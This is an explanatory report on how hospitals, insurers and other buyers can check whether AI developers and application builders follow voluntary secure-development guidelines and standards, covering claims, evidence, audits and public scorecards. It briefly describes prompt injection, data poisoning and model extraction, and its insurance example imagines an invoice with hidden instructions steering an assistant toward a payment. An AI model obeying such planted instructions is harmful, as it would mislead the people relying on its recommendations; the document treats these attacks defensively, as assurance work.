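# Verifying that AI developers follow voluntary secure-development guidelines, including for hosted models and APIs

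## What the guidelines ask and why following them is hard to confirm

Secure-development guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) are published advice on how to design, build, release and run an AI system so that attackers cannot easily steal it, corrupt it or turn it against its users. Governments and standards bodies write most of them. They are usually voluntary, meaning no law requires a developer (any organisation that builds an AI model or a product containing one) to follow them, and they rarely provide for inspections. A hospital that wants to know whether the supplier of its triage software follows such a guideline has to check for itself or pay someone else to. The methods for checking come largely from ordinary software security, where buyers have had the same problem with suppliers' code for years.

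### The 2023 guidelines

Several current texts derive from *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released in November 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries. It has 17 short entries, grouped under four stages of a system's life. It covers all kinds of machine learning, and CISA stressed at the launch that it applied to all AI systems, not just the most advanced models.

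The agencies wanted developers to maintain normal cyber security and add defences against attacks specific to machine learning. These include prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model reads, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model's training data. An attacker may also reconstruct a model, or recover some of its training data, by sending it many queries.

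At the design stage, the agencies ask developers to model the threats to their systems. Developers should work out what would happen if an AI component were compromised or behaved unexpectedly, and document the decisions that follow. The agencies also ask them to treat any external model as untrusted code. A file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can contain a hidden program that runs when someone loads the file, so developers should scan such files and open them in isolation.

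The guidelines for the development stage mostly cover suppliers and documentation. A developer should hold its AI suppliers to the standards it applies to its other software, and should have an alternative ready for critical systems in case a supplier doesn't meet them. It should document its models, datasets and system prompts (the standing instructions that steer a model), including where the training data came from and how the system is likely to fail.

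For deployment, the guidelines make the unusually precise request that developers compute and share a cryptographic hash or signature of the model file as soon as the model is trained. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, so a recipient can tell whether its copy matches the one the developer released. The agencies also ask developers to evaluate security before release, for example by red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would.

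Once the system is running, the developer should log its inputs, as far as privacy law allows, so that investigators can later reconstruct an attack or misuse. The developer should treat a major update like a new version, because changing the data, the model or a prompt can change how the system behaves. It should also help customers prepare for updates, for instance by giving them a preview.

NCSC and its partners wrote the guidelines mainly for organisations that use hosted models or external APIs. A hosted model runs on servers that an organisation owns or rents, and people reach it over a network. An external API (application programming interface) lets a product send requests to a model or service that another company runs. If the hospital's triage software passes each patient's description of symptoms to a model at an AI company and displays the answer, it is using an external API.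 The software's supplier does not hold the model's weights, its training data or any record of how the AI company made it, but the supplier is still part of the guidelines' main audience.

A note in NCSC's 2023 text defines a "provider" as any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. Both the triage supplier and the AI company fit this definition. To distinguish them, "model provider" here means only the company that runs a model and lets others use it over a network, and "application builder" means a developer, such as the triage supplier, whose product uses a model from a model provider.

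### From advice to a European Standard

The 2023 text describes, in the second person, what a well-run organisation does. On 31 January 2025 the British government recast this advice as something closer to a specification, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The Code consists of numbered provisions under 13 principles. Most provisions use "should" for a recommendation or "shall" for a requirement, but the Code is voluntary, so even its requirements bind only those who choose to follow it. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan.

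The government intended the Code as the basis for an international standard at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI published a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. After an approval process between September and December, it adopted the text as a European Standard on 8 December 2025 and published it that month as EN 304 223. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the Code's 13 principles in much the same wording.

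Four of the principles concern design: staff awareness of threats, security as a design goal, threat and risk management, and human responsibility for the system. Five concern development: tracking assets, securing infrastructure, securing the supply chain, testing, and documenting data, models and prompts. The only deployment principle covers communication with end-users. Two maintenance principles cover updates and monitoring. The last principle covers the safe disposal of data and models at end of life, which the 2023 guidelines did not treat as a separate stage.

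ETSI assigns nearly every principle to one or more roles. A Developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A System Operator embeds or deploys one within its infrastructure, or maintains it. A Data Custodian controls permissions for the data and is responsible for its integrity. One company can hold several roles, and several companies can be Data Custodians for the same system.

The choice between "shall" and "should" matters a good deal when the model belongs to someone else. A Developer or System Operator that works with an external provider "shall" carry out a due diligence assessment of that provider, but only "should" ensure that it follows the standard. Developers "should" log changes to system prompts and other settings, and sharing the log with companies that depend on the model is optional. The 2023 request for hashes is now a requirement, but only for model components that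 a Developer makes available to others. On a plain reading, the requirement does not apply to a model provider that never lets its weights leave its own servers, because it makes no such file available.

A software company may ignore EN 304 223 unless a law that applies to the company, or a contract it has signed, invokes the standard. The document is called a "European Standard" and its front matter sets deadlines, but those apply to national standards bodies, which were to publish or endorse the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard by 30 September 2026. The hospital could write the standard into its purchase contract, which would make the "shall" requirements binding on that supplier for that product.

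### The software side: NIST's framework

NCSC and its partners aligned their guidelines closely with the *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for software in general. Its practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. NIST breaks each practice into tasks and illustrates them with optional examples. The practices describe outcomes, and NIST states explicitly that they are not meant as a checklist.

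Assessors have nonetheless built on the SSDF. In July 2026, the security non-profit CIS and the software assurance forum SAFECode updated their joint guide to assessing software security practices (CIS and SAFECode, 2026). The guide links SSDF practices to the development artefacts that can demonstrate them. This experience with evidence is the main reason to use a software framework to check AI developers.

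NIST has also issued an AI supplement to the SSDF, SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). It extends the SSDF's general practices to what AI developers make. For example, where the SSDF calls for secure storage of code, the supplement adds model weights, training pipelines and reward models (models that score another model's outputs during training). It doesn't cover the deployment and operation of AI systems, so it offers little guidance on the last two of NCSC's four stages.

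Version 1.1 of the SSDF, published in February 2022, remained the final version until at least late May 2026. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft successor, came out on 17 December 2025 and was open for comment until the end of January. It adds a practice on continuous improvement and another on robust and reliable updates, under which customers should preferably control any update to the software. That would matter to anyone whose product relies on a model that another company can change. NIST planned to publish the final text by 31 March 2026 but missed the date. Its project page, updated on 13 April, still presented 1.1 as final, and at the end of May its page on *Executive Order 14306*, the order behind the revision, still showed only the draft. NIST's *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), a demonstration guide released for comment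 in September, cites the SSDF (SP 800-218) without a version number, so it does not show whether 1.2 had become final by then. Anyone who writes the SSDF into a contract or an audit should check which version is current and name it.

Booth and colleagues have their own names for the parties. The terms line up roughly as follows.

| Term used here | NCSC | ETSI | Booth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
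| Model provider | Provider | Developer, usually also System Operator | AI model producer |
| Application builder | Provider to its customers, but a user of the model it builds on | System Operator, and Developer if it creates or adapts the AI system | AI system producer |
| Customer | User | System Operator if it deploys the system itself; its staff are End-users | AI system acquirer |

### Assurance and its forms

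Assurance is justified confidence that a statement about security is true, and also the work that produces that confidence. Suppose the triage supplier tells the hospital that a second engineer approves every change to its system prompt before release. That is a claim, which is a single statement derived from a guideline and specific enough for someone to find true or false. Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as a change log, an interview with the engineer who approves the changes, a test result or a signed record.

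The hospital might start with a self-attestation, the developer's signed statement that it follows the stated practices. This takes little effort and records who made the promise, but the hospital still has to trust the party with the most to gain. In an independent audit, an outside party collects and tests the evidence itself. For example, an auditor might pick 30 prompt changes at random from the past year and ask to see the approval for each.

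A certificate is an assessment body's formal statement that a defined scope met a defined standard. Readers tend to check the standard and overlook the scope. Even a genuine certificate for the triage supplier's billing system would give the hospital no information about the product it is buying.

### Why compliance is hard to confirm

NCSC and its partners published no list of organisations that follow the 2023 guidelines. They thanked 17 contributors, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Helping to draft the guidelines did not commit contributors to following them, though a hurried buyer could mistake the acknowledgements for a list of adopters.

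There is also no pass mark and no assessor. The agencies accept that some of the guidelines will not apply directly to every organisation. This is sensible, but it means that a developer can leave out entries and still say in good faith that it follows the text. A developer that did everything under all 17 headings would make the same statement. ETSI has gone further, with a companion specification, TS 104 216, on assessing conformance to EN 304 223. A customer that relies on the 2023 text has to decide for itself how much a developer must do to count as following it.

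Much of the advice also calls for judgement. A developer should be confident that AI is the right tool for the task, and should release a system only after "appropriate and effective" security evaluation. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether the same week of red teaming was enough. Splitting the guidelines into claims removes some of this vagueness, but someone still has to decide what "appropriate" means for triage software compared with a tool that suggests recipes.

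Confidentiality also makes compliance hard to confirm. The best evidence of secure development includes threat models, access logs and the results of attacks on the developer's own product, all of which would help an attacker. In their guidelines, NCSC and its partners endorse "radical transparency" but also ask developers to treat logs as sensitive and to protect their prompts and their assessments of unsafe capabilities. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a developer that refuses to hand over a log is following good practice or evading scrutiny.

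Some of the evidence may not exist. Developers can track source code line by line, but the final weights emerge only from training and fine-tuning, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge limits in tracking every aspect of data collection, processing and training. They advise developers to document the parts that secure practices do not cover. A checker can usefully ask for this documentation, since a developer that claims full coverage is claiming more than NIST's specialists think is easy to achieve.

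A checker's findings start to go out of date immediately. Mondaq's *Rethinking Risk Assessments For Tech Transactions And Mergers And Acquisitions* describes technology buyers who routinely accept audit reports, test summaries and questionnaires that may be months or years old by the time a deal closes. Hosted software makes this worse. When CISA and its partners revised their guidance on software bills of materials (lists of the components in a piece of software) in 2026, they found cloud services hard to cover, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026), because the software changes constantly, a new list for every change could create too much paperwork, and the company that builds a service may not be the one that runs it.

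That division of labour causes the most trouble for products built on someone else's model. In 2023, NCSC and its partners recognised that users, including application builders, typically lack the visibility or the expertise to judge the risks of the systems they use. They recommended that the makers of AI components take responsibility for security further down the chain and warn others of any risk they could not remove. Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that assigns each practice to a party and specifies how that party will attest to it. Both ideas depend on the model provider's cooperation, which a small application builder may have little power to demand. The hospital could audit its triage supplier thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still not know who at the AI company can copy or alter the model.

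## Turning a guideline into claims that can be checked

The seventh principle of EN 304 223, "Secure the supply chain", is an instruction, so a checker first has to turn it into claims that can be true or false of a company, such as "the supplier tested this model before patients used it". The choice of claims largely determines the result, since almost any developer can satisfy a lenient list.

### Principles Based Assurance

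NCSC has a general method for doing this, called Principles Based Assurance (PBA). It introduced PBA in 2021 for all kinds of technology products, and NCSC-approved test facilities were still using it in April 2026, according to an archived copy of NCSC's *Assuring technology*.

The method starts from principles that each describe an ideal state. Duncan A, NCSC's principal technical director for assurance, acknowledged in *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* (2022) that the published principles were not precise enough for a repeatable assessment. NCSC therefore restructures each set of principles into an "Assurance Principles and Claims" document. Under each principle, the document lists claims that would all be true if a product achieved what the principle intends.

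NCSC finds the claims by drawing a tree. It puts the principle, reworded as a statement, at the top, and narrower statements that would together justify it underneath. It keeps splitting these statements until a developer can evidence the lowest claims "simply and objectively" (*Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims*, 2025). For a principle about outside components, one branch might run from "the developer manages the risks of other people's code" to "no tampered component gets into the product", then to "the developer verifies each component before using it".

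The technique comes from safety engineering. *Assurance by Principle* (Spencer, 2023), a University of Warwick study of PBA's design and pilot phases, traces it to Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, who developed it in the 1990s. They used it for safety cases, the structured arguments that operators of hazardous systems use to justify their belief that the systems are safe enough.

A developer can apply the method to itself with NCSC's *Software Security Code of Practice Self-Assessment Template*, which accompanies a British code for software vendors. The May 2025 version has 14 principles under four themes: design and development, the build environment, deployment and maintenance, and communication with customers. It lists 43 claims under those principles. The developer enters its evidence for each claim in one column and its arguments or assumptions in another. The argument explains why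 the evidence supports the claim, or what follows if it doesn't.

NCSC has filled in only one row as an example, and the developer in it falls short. The claim is that the developer has documented its development framework, but the evidence is that it has no formal process. The argument is that its team will therefore work inconsistently.

NCSC wrote these claims for ordinary software, and some fit AI products better than others. The table below compares what a developer could show for a code library it downloads and for a model behind an external API, under each of the five claims in principle 1.2, on third-party components.

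| Claim, in short | Evidence for a downloaded library | Evidence for a model behind an external API |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.1 The developer identifies and documents all third-party components | A list of libraries with version numbers | The provider's name, the model's name and its exact version, if the provider discloses one |
| 1.2.2 It verifies the integrity of components and updates | A match between each file's hash and the publisher's | None of this kind, because the developer never receives a file |
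| 1.2.3 It tests each component before first deploying it | Test results dated before release | The same, with tests run through the API |
| 1.2.4 It tests updates to components | Test results for each update | The same, but only if the provider announces changes or offers fixed versions |
| 1.2.5 It has processes to manage and deploy updates | Records of its own update decisions | A plan for responding to updates that the provider deploys |

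The triage supplier from the hospital example would have trouble meeting claim 1.2.2. NCSC wants an assessor using PBA to go beyond recording "not met" and work out what the gap means for the principle, usually by expressing it as a risk. Here the risk is that the model answering patients today isn't the one the supplier tested, and that the supplier wouldn't notice. The hospital can accept that risk or require the supplier to repeat its tests every week.

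Meeting every claim under a principle doesn't guarantee that a developer meets the principle itself. According to NCSC, a vendor with good evidence for every claim can say in good faith that it meets the principle. But some of NCSC's principles also come with lists of techniques, and Spencer points out that a product can use every technique on a list without making a strong case for the principle. The claims for Principle 1.2 leave a similar gap. The principle covers assessing the risks of third-party components, but none of its five claims is about a risk assessment, so a developer could list, verify and test every component without asking whether it should use a particular one at all.

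The lists also vary between documents. NCSC's product-testing document has the same four themes but includes two more claims. One is that the developer regularly reviews who still needs access to the build environment, where it compiles and packages its software. The other is that it publishes an incident support plan. A developer using only the May 2025 template would not have to show that it does these access reviews, so a checker should name the document and version as well as the method.

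### A statement of risk or a pass mark

PBA replaced a British scheme called Commercial Product Assurance, in which laboratories tested products against detailed criteria and passed or failed each one. Spencer reports concerns that the scheme encouraged box-ticking. Policymakers also worried that buyers would choose a certified product over a better one because a certificate is a good defence if something goes wrong.

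Under PBA, the customer gets a statement of the risks that the product hasn't been shown to manage, and has to decide what to do about them. NCSC issues a certificate when an approved facility has validated the evidence, but Duncan A explains that this confirms only that the evidence and the risk statement came from a proper process. A product with a long list of serious risks could therefore be certified.

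Spencer includes a fictionalised assessment, from another NCSC scheme, that shows how much a pass or fail can leave out. The claim is "Changes to the configuration shall be logged." The assessor finds that the system keeps a few logs on individual devices, that staff read them only after something has gone wrong, and that some changes are not logged at all. One inspector with a checklist might pass this system because logs exist, and another might fail it because they are incomplete. The written finding is more useful than either verdict because the customer learns from it that someone could alter the system without leaving a record.

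The method also adapts to products its designers didn't foresee, because the manufacturer of a new kind of product can propose its own claims in place of NCSC's. UKAuthority's *NCSC points to principles based assurance for technology* reports NCSC's view that principles work best for systems with many possible uses, and fixed standards for narrower ones. A general-purpose model, which one customer might use for triage and another for recipes, is clearly a system with many possible uses.

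This flexibility makes results hard to compare. A hospital with bids from five suppliers may not be able to rank them using five narrative reports by five evaluators. Spencer expects some evaluators to become known as more cautious than others, and doubts that anyone can strictly define an equal amount of evaluation for two different products. He also warns that a vendor could commission several evaluations and show customers only the most favorable, so he recommends a central registry and a rule that each new report must cite the earlier ones. Evaluators could also abuse the process by marking claims as unsupported to sell more work. PBA doesn't produce a yes-or-no result, so a strict regulator can't easily use it.

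SAFECode argued for common requirements in January 2026, after the US government stopped requiring all its software vendors to attest to the same list of secure practices. It warned that if each agency now writes its own list, vendors will spend time on different paperwork for each agency that they could have spent on security.

A buyer can get much of the benefit of both approaches by setting the claims in advance, using the same ones for every bidder, and asking for a written finding on each. This limits how generously anyone can read the guideline while keeping the detail that a pass-or-fail result would lose.

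It also helps to agree on what evidence to expect. The guide that CIS and SAFECode updated in July comes with a spreadsheet of the artefacts, such as documents and records, that a secure development process should produce. Lipner (2026) writes in *Secure by Design v1.1* that the guide underlies a new ETSI standard on software security, and that work on the standard exposed unclear and inconsistent entries, which the new version corrects. According to CIS, the guide also maps practices to roles in an organisation, so a checker knows whom to ask.

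SAFECode argues that a mature security programme produces such artefacts through its normal work. A checker can therefore ask for a record made before the check, which is harder to fake than a compliance document written for it. But the spreadsheet builds on NIST's software framework, so a checker would have to add AI-specific items, such as prompt-injection test results.

### How wording decides what can be checked

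A claim derived from EN 304 223 should preserve the difference between "shall" and "should". Provision 5.1.2-7, on external providers, contains one of each, so a checker needs two claims. The first is that the firm assessed its provider, which is required and can be confirmed with a dated report. The second is that the firm made sure the provider follows the standard, which is only recommended, so failing to do it is not a breach. A firm can therefore meet the requirement even if it finds that the provider ignores the standard entirely and signs the contract anyway.

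ETSI is also lenient about other provisions that depend on another company. A System Operator "should" obtain assurance that outside parties can address the security risks they are responsible for, and a firm "should" ensure that its contracts with cloud operators support compliance. ETSI is stricter about what a firm can do alone. Developers and System Operators "shall" re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, which an application builder can do through the API without anyone's permission.

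A guideline's verbs need the same attention. Under provision 5.2.2-1, firms "shall" evaluate their access controls and "identify appropriate measures" to secure their APIs, models and data. A firm could meet the literal wording by identifying measures that it never introduces, so the checker should write a claim about measures that are in operation. In a similar example that Spencer quotes, NCSC's reviewers suggested replacing "ensure" with "demonstrate" in an evaluator's work plan, because an evaluator can show whether a developer does something but can't ensure that it does.

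Some provisions can be checked almost as written. For example, firms "shall" publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how outsiders can report security flaws, and anyone can check online whether they have. Others depend on adjectives that need interpreting, such as "appropriate measures" or the "proportionate protections" that developers must give to confidential training data and model weights.

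For words like these, the two sides should agree on a threshold before anyone looks at the evidence. The hospital and its supplier might decide that "appropriate" access control means three things: every account that can change the system prompt needs a second login factor, a manager reviews the list of those accounts every 90 days, and departing staff lose access within one working day. These numbers are debatable, but if the two sides wait to settle them until they have seen the supplier's access list, both have an incentive to call whatever it contains appropriate, because the hospital wants the software and the supplier wants to sell it.

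### ETSI's test method for consumer devices

ETSI's companion specification, TS 104 216, is meant to answer many of these questions for AI. ETSI cited it in December 2025 but gave no date or version number. In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice that Wired-Gov carried on 16 January 2026, the trade association techUK said the specification was still in development. No published text had been found by early December 2026, so its method is unknown. Anyone planning an assessment can check ETSI's catalogue for it first.

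The closest precedent is TS 103 701, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2021), which laboratories use to test connected household devices such as smart locks and thermostats against an earlier baseline standard. The procedure has six phases:

1. The supplier identifies the device.
2. It answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each provision of the standard, and justifies every "no" and "not applicable".
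3. For each "yes", it describes how the device meets the provision.
4. The laboratory checks that these answers are allowed and plausible.
5. The laboratory runs the tests.
6. It gives an overall verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

A supplier can't pass if it answers "no" to a mandatory provision, but it may decline a recommended one if it gives a reason. The laboratory also checks for false "not applicable" answers. For example, a supplier can't give that answer to a provision about updates if the device has any update mechanism.

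For most provisions, the laboratory checks the supplier's documentation and tests the device. For passwords, it reads the supplier's description of how the device generates them and judges whether each device will have its own password. It then scans the device over the network for login mechanisms that the supplier left out of the description. Someone assessing an AI application could do the same by reading the builder's description of its defences against prompt injection and then attacking the application.

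A device fails if it fails a single provision. However, if that provision was only a recommendation, the supplier can withdraw its "yes", give a justification and pass based on the remaining results. Two devices with the same verdict may therefore meet quite different numbers of recommendations. ETSI notes that publishing the supplier's answers with the verdict provides transparency, and a buyer should ask for both.

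ETSI's specification also has a good way to handle vague words. The baseline standard calls for "best practice" cryptography, and the laboratory compares the device's methods with a recognised catalogue. If a method is not listed, the supplier has to produce evidence, such as a risk analysis, that it suits the purpose. But ETSI accepts that general provisions can't yield exact criteria for every product, and leaves some details to whoever runs the assessment scheme. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has had to supply such details in its *Amendments for Conformance Assessments based on ETSI EN 303 645/TS 103 701*. TS 104 216 may need similar additions, because EN 304 223 is just as general.

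The precedent is weakest for hosted models. A laboratory can test a smart lock directly, but ETSI assumes that the laboratory has no control over the online services the lock relies on. A model accessed through an external API is such a service. The supplier's statement, the justified exceptions and the "inconclusive" verdict transfer easily to AI, but many of the hands-on tests don't.

### A worked example: due diligence on a model provider

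Suppose a firm called Larkfield sells an assistant to insurance companies. The assistant reads the repair invoices and a policyholder's account of an accident, then recommends that the insurer pay, refuse or ask for more information. An employee of the insurer decides. Larkfield wrote the software around the model, but a model provider owns the model, and Larkfield accesses it through an external API.

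An insurer wants to know whether Larkfield did "due diligence on the model provider". Before looking at any evidence, the two companies agree on five claims, based on provisions of EN 304 223 about external providers, data use, testing, responsibility for risks and the protection of model weights. The companies set the deadlines and other details themselves.

| Claim | Acceptable evidence | Failing case | When it is not applicable |
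|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Larkfield assessed the provider's security, including AI-specific risks, before the assistant handled real insurance claims | A signed, dated report that names the API service and covers prompt injection | The report is dated after launch, or covers only the provider's consumer chatbot | Larkfield runs the model itself, so no outside provider is involved |
| 2. The provider may not train on policyholders' data and must delete it within 30 days | The signed contract, and account settings that the assessor watches Larkfield open | The only evidence is a web page that the provider can change at will, or the settings allow training | The assistant is still on trial and processes only invented data |
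| 3. Larkfield ran its security tests on each model version before customers used it | Test results and a log of version changes, with dates that agree | Larkfield tested a version after switching to it, or can't tell which version it uses | Customers have not yet used any version |
| 4. The provider must tell Larkfield within 72 hours of discovering a security incident that affects its data | A contract clause, and a record that a test message reached the right person | The clause says only "promptly", or notices go to a former employee | Larkfield buys access through a cloud company, which then has to meet the same claim |
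| 5. An outside assessor has tested the provider's limits on who can copy the model's weights | An independent report that covers this model and describes the tests | The report covers a different service, or only the provider's offices | The weights are already public |

The last column needs as much care as the others, because marking a claim "not applicable" is an easy way to avoid an awkward question. Claim 5 is pointless when the weights are public, since anyone can copy them. But someone at the provider could still alter the copy that serves Larkfield, and the insurer may want a separate claim about that.

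For claim 5, an existing audit report may make a new investigation unnecessary. ETSI lets a laboratory accept outside evidence about a device if the evidence's scope fits the provision, the tests it describes serve the same purpose, and the testing went deep enough. The insurer can apply the same conditions to any report the model provider supplies.

The insurer should then ask how the due diligence could still be poor even if all five claims were true. Safety engineers call a condition that would make this possible a defeater. Spencer reports that a 2020 revision of the claims method added a deliberate search for defeaters, because people building a case tend to notice only what supports it. In this case, the provider might run its model on another company's servers, so policyholders' data would pass through a business that none of the claims mentions. Larkfield would then have to add a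 claim about that company or explain why the existing claims are enough.

Suppose the assessor finds good evidence for claims 1, 2 and 4. The log for claim 3 shows that Larkfield switched to a new model version on 3 March and finished testing it on 7 March. For claim 5, the provider says an audit report exists but refuses to share it.

Larkfield fails under rules like those for consumer devices, because claim 3 rests on a "shall" provision that Larkfield did not meet. Claim 5 is inconclusive because nobody has shown whether the provider's controls are good or bad.

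A PBA assessor would report the same facts as two risks. The first is that a fraudulent invoice with hidden instructions might have led the assistant to recommend a payment during the four days it used a model that Larkfield had not finished testing. The insurer can ask its staff to re-examine the payments from those days. The second is that someone could copy the weights and look for inputs that fool the model, without Larkfield or the provider being able to see it. Larkfield can't fix that alone, so the insurer has to accept the risk, press for the report, or insist on a provider that will share one.

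## Checking the developer's own statements

When a model provider refuses to share its audit report, as in the Larkfield example, the insurer can still read what the provider has published. Safety policies, technical reports and signed declarations take little effort to check, and they commit the developer to claims that an auditor can test later. But the developer chooses what goes into them, and researchers looking for security details in the leading companies' documents have often found none.

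### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to protect their unreleased model weights, including from their own staff, and to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. These two commitments overlap with NCSC's guidelines and EN 304 223. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

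Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared the commitments with what all 16 companies had published. They divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two of the researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They counted only documents the companies had released by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports.

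The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the yes-or-no questions and disagreed on the other 117. The whole group discussed each disagreement until it reached a decision, refining its criteria along the way.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which had three indicators. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI described a secure environment for their weights. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI described limits on which staff could access them. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting threats from insiders. No other frontier model developer met any of these indicators.

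The study contains two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, because the researchers scored Palantir in two ways. Palantir had published nothing relevant, but the researchers did not believe it developed frontier models. In their tables they gave it full marks by default, so ten companies have zero and the average is 22.9%. In their summary they counted it as an eleventh zero, which lowers the average to 17%. The lower figure better reflects how much the companies had disclosed.

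The same rule explains much of the highest average score, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Half of the companies received full marks because they made no models that produce either. Comparing companies fairly therefore requires knowing how a scorecard treats "not applicable".

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may not follow the practice, may follow it without disclosing it, or may have published a statement that narrowly fails to meet the criterion. Anthropic, for example, did not receive a point because it had described its tools for managing access but had not specifically written that they restricted access to model weights. Salesforce sells a service for detecting insider threats, but the researchers found no clear sign that it used the service to protect its own AI systems.

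Companies have good reason to withhold security details, which can help an attacker. They had also promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so silence about weights did not break a promise. Wang and colleagues accept both points but reply that at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose as much without great harm.

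Positive scores should also be read with caution, because they rest on the company's word. Some companies had published accounts of how they kept the commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with parts of them. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but had not stated that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta counted its public reports on its models as "information sharing", but the researchers awarded points under that commitment only for sharing information that was not already public.

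The researchers preferred Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each of its commitments next to the actions it has taken. A checker can ask for evidence of each action, though the page does not prove that the actions were sufficient.

### Later scorecards

The White House study stops at the end of 2024, and newer scorecards show some change since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. Eight of them met the indicator for disclosing how they prevent people from copying or releasing the weights of their main model without permission.

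The two studies used different indicators and have only six companies in common, so the later result is not a simple improvement on the earlier one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earned marks on weight security in both studies. IBM earned none in the first but earned the point in the second, and Meta earned none in either.

Part of the change came from the index itself. Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit reports on their practices, then showed each company its draft scores and invited it to respond. The average score rose by almost ten points during that exchange, and the researchers report that the index led some companies to publish new information about how they protect their weights. Some companies may have disclosed less earlier only because nobody had asked. An insurer or a hospital that finds no public information should therefore ask the company before drawing any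 conclusion.

Wan and colleagues also argue that companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security. They note that Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information, both disclosed enough to earn the point. But the indicator requires only a description of the measures, so a company could earn the point with safeguards that do not work.

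The average score for general openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although the researchers had changed many of the indicators. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. The researchers suggest that business customers need more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. If so, application builders may have more influence over disclosure than the public does.

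In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies using only the policies in which they explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Scores for measures against model theft ranged from 0% for xAI and Naver to 74% for Amazon. Amazon's policy has almost three pages on its security infrastructure and names specific encryption standards. In its policy, xAI states that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" without describing them. A checker could test Amazon's description against its systems but would struggle to prove xAI's statement false.

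Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40%. Both described their security in detail for models at one level of risk but only in outline for the next level up, where a theft would do more harm. They were the only companies to mention having outsiders verify that their measures were sufficient, but neither firmly committed to this at every level.

These scores are for written promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with excellent security but a short policy would score badly, while one that ignored its own detailed policy would score well. They cite a broken promise outside security. xAI's policy committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. Policies also change. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the May 2025 version of its policy that the study had assessed.

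The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader scorecard but less useful on this question. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published it in July and graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. But the institute could not assess what the companies spend on protecting their weights, because they rarely publish it. It also had to assume that official company reports were truthful. If Larkfield's insurer chose a model provider by overall grade, it would learn very little about whether someone could copy that provider's weights.

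*Silent Updates* (2026) scores what model providers disclose after they release a model. As with the White House study, a low score reflects missing public information and is not evidence of misconduct.

### The US federal form

In a self-attestation, a named person signs a statement that someone outside the company has usually worded, so the company has less room to be vague than it does on its own web page. The largest experiment with self-attestation in software security was the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*, which US federal agencies had to collect from their software suppliers until January 2026.

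The form was a response to the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders reached government networks through a tampered update to a commercial product. An executive order in May 2021 told NIST to identify secure development practices. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-22-18. It required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from a software producer before using its product. The rule applied to software developed after 14 September 2022 and to major new versions of older software, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026). CISA finalised the common form in 2024, after receiving 110 sets of comments.

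The form covered a selection of practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, in four groups:

1. The producer builds the software in secure environments, for example by separating them from its other systems, requiring multi-factor login and monitoring for intruders.
2. It makes a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, using automated tools or comparable processes.
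3. It keeps records of where its own code and third-party components came from, as far as is feasible.
4. It checks for vulnerabilities before each release, has a policy for fixing them, and runs a programme through which outsiders can report them.

The signer had to be the chief executive or an employee whom the chief executive had chosen and who had authority to bind the company. A security engineer therefore could not sign alone, and the signer would often have to rely on what the engineers said.

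A producer that could not attest to every practice had to identify the ones it was missing, explain how it was reducing the resulting risks, and provide a dated plan for adopting them. The agency could still use the software if it found this response satisfactory and asked OMB for an extension. A producer could also submit an assessment by an approved outside assessor instead of its own statement.

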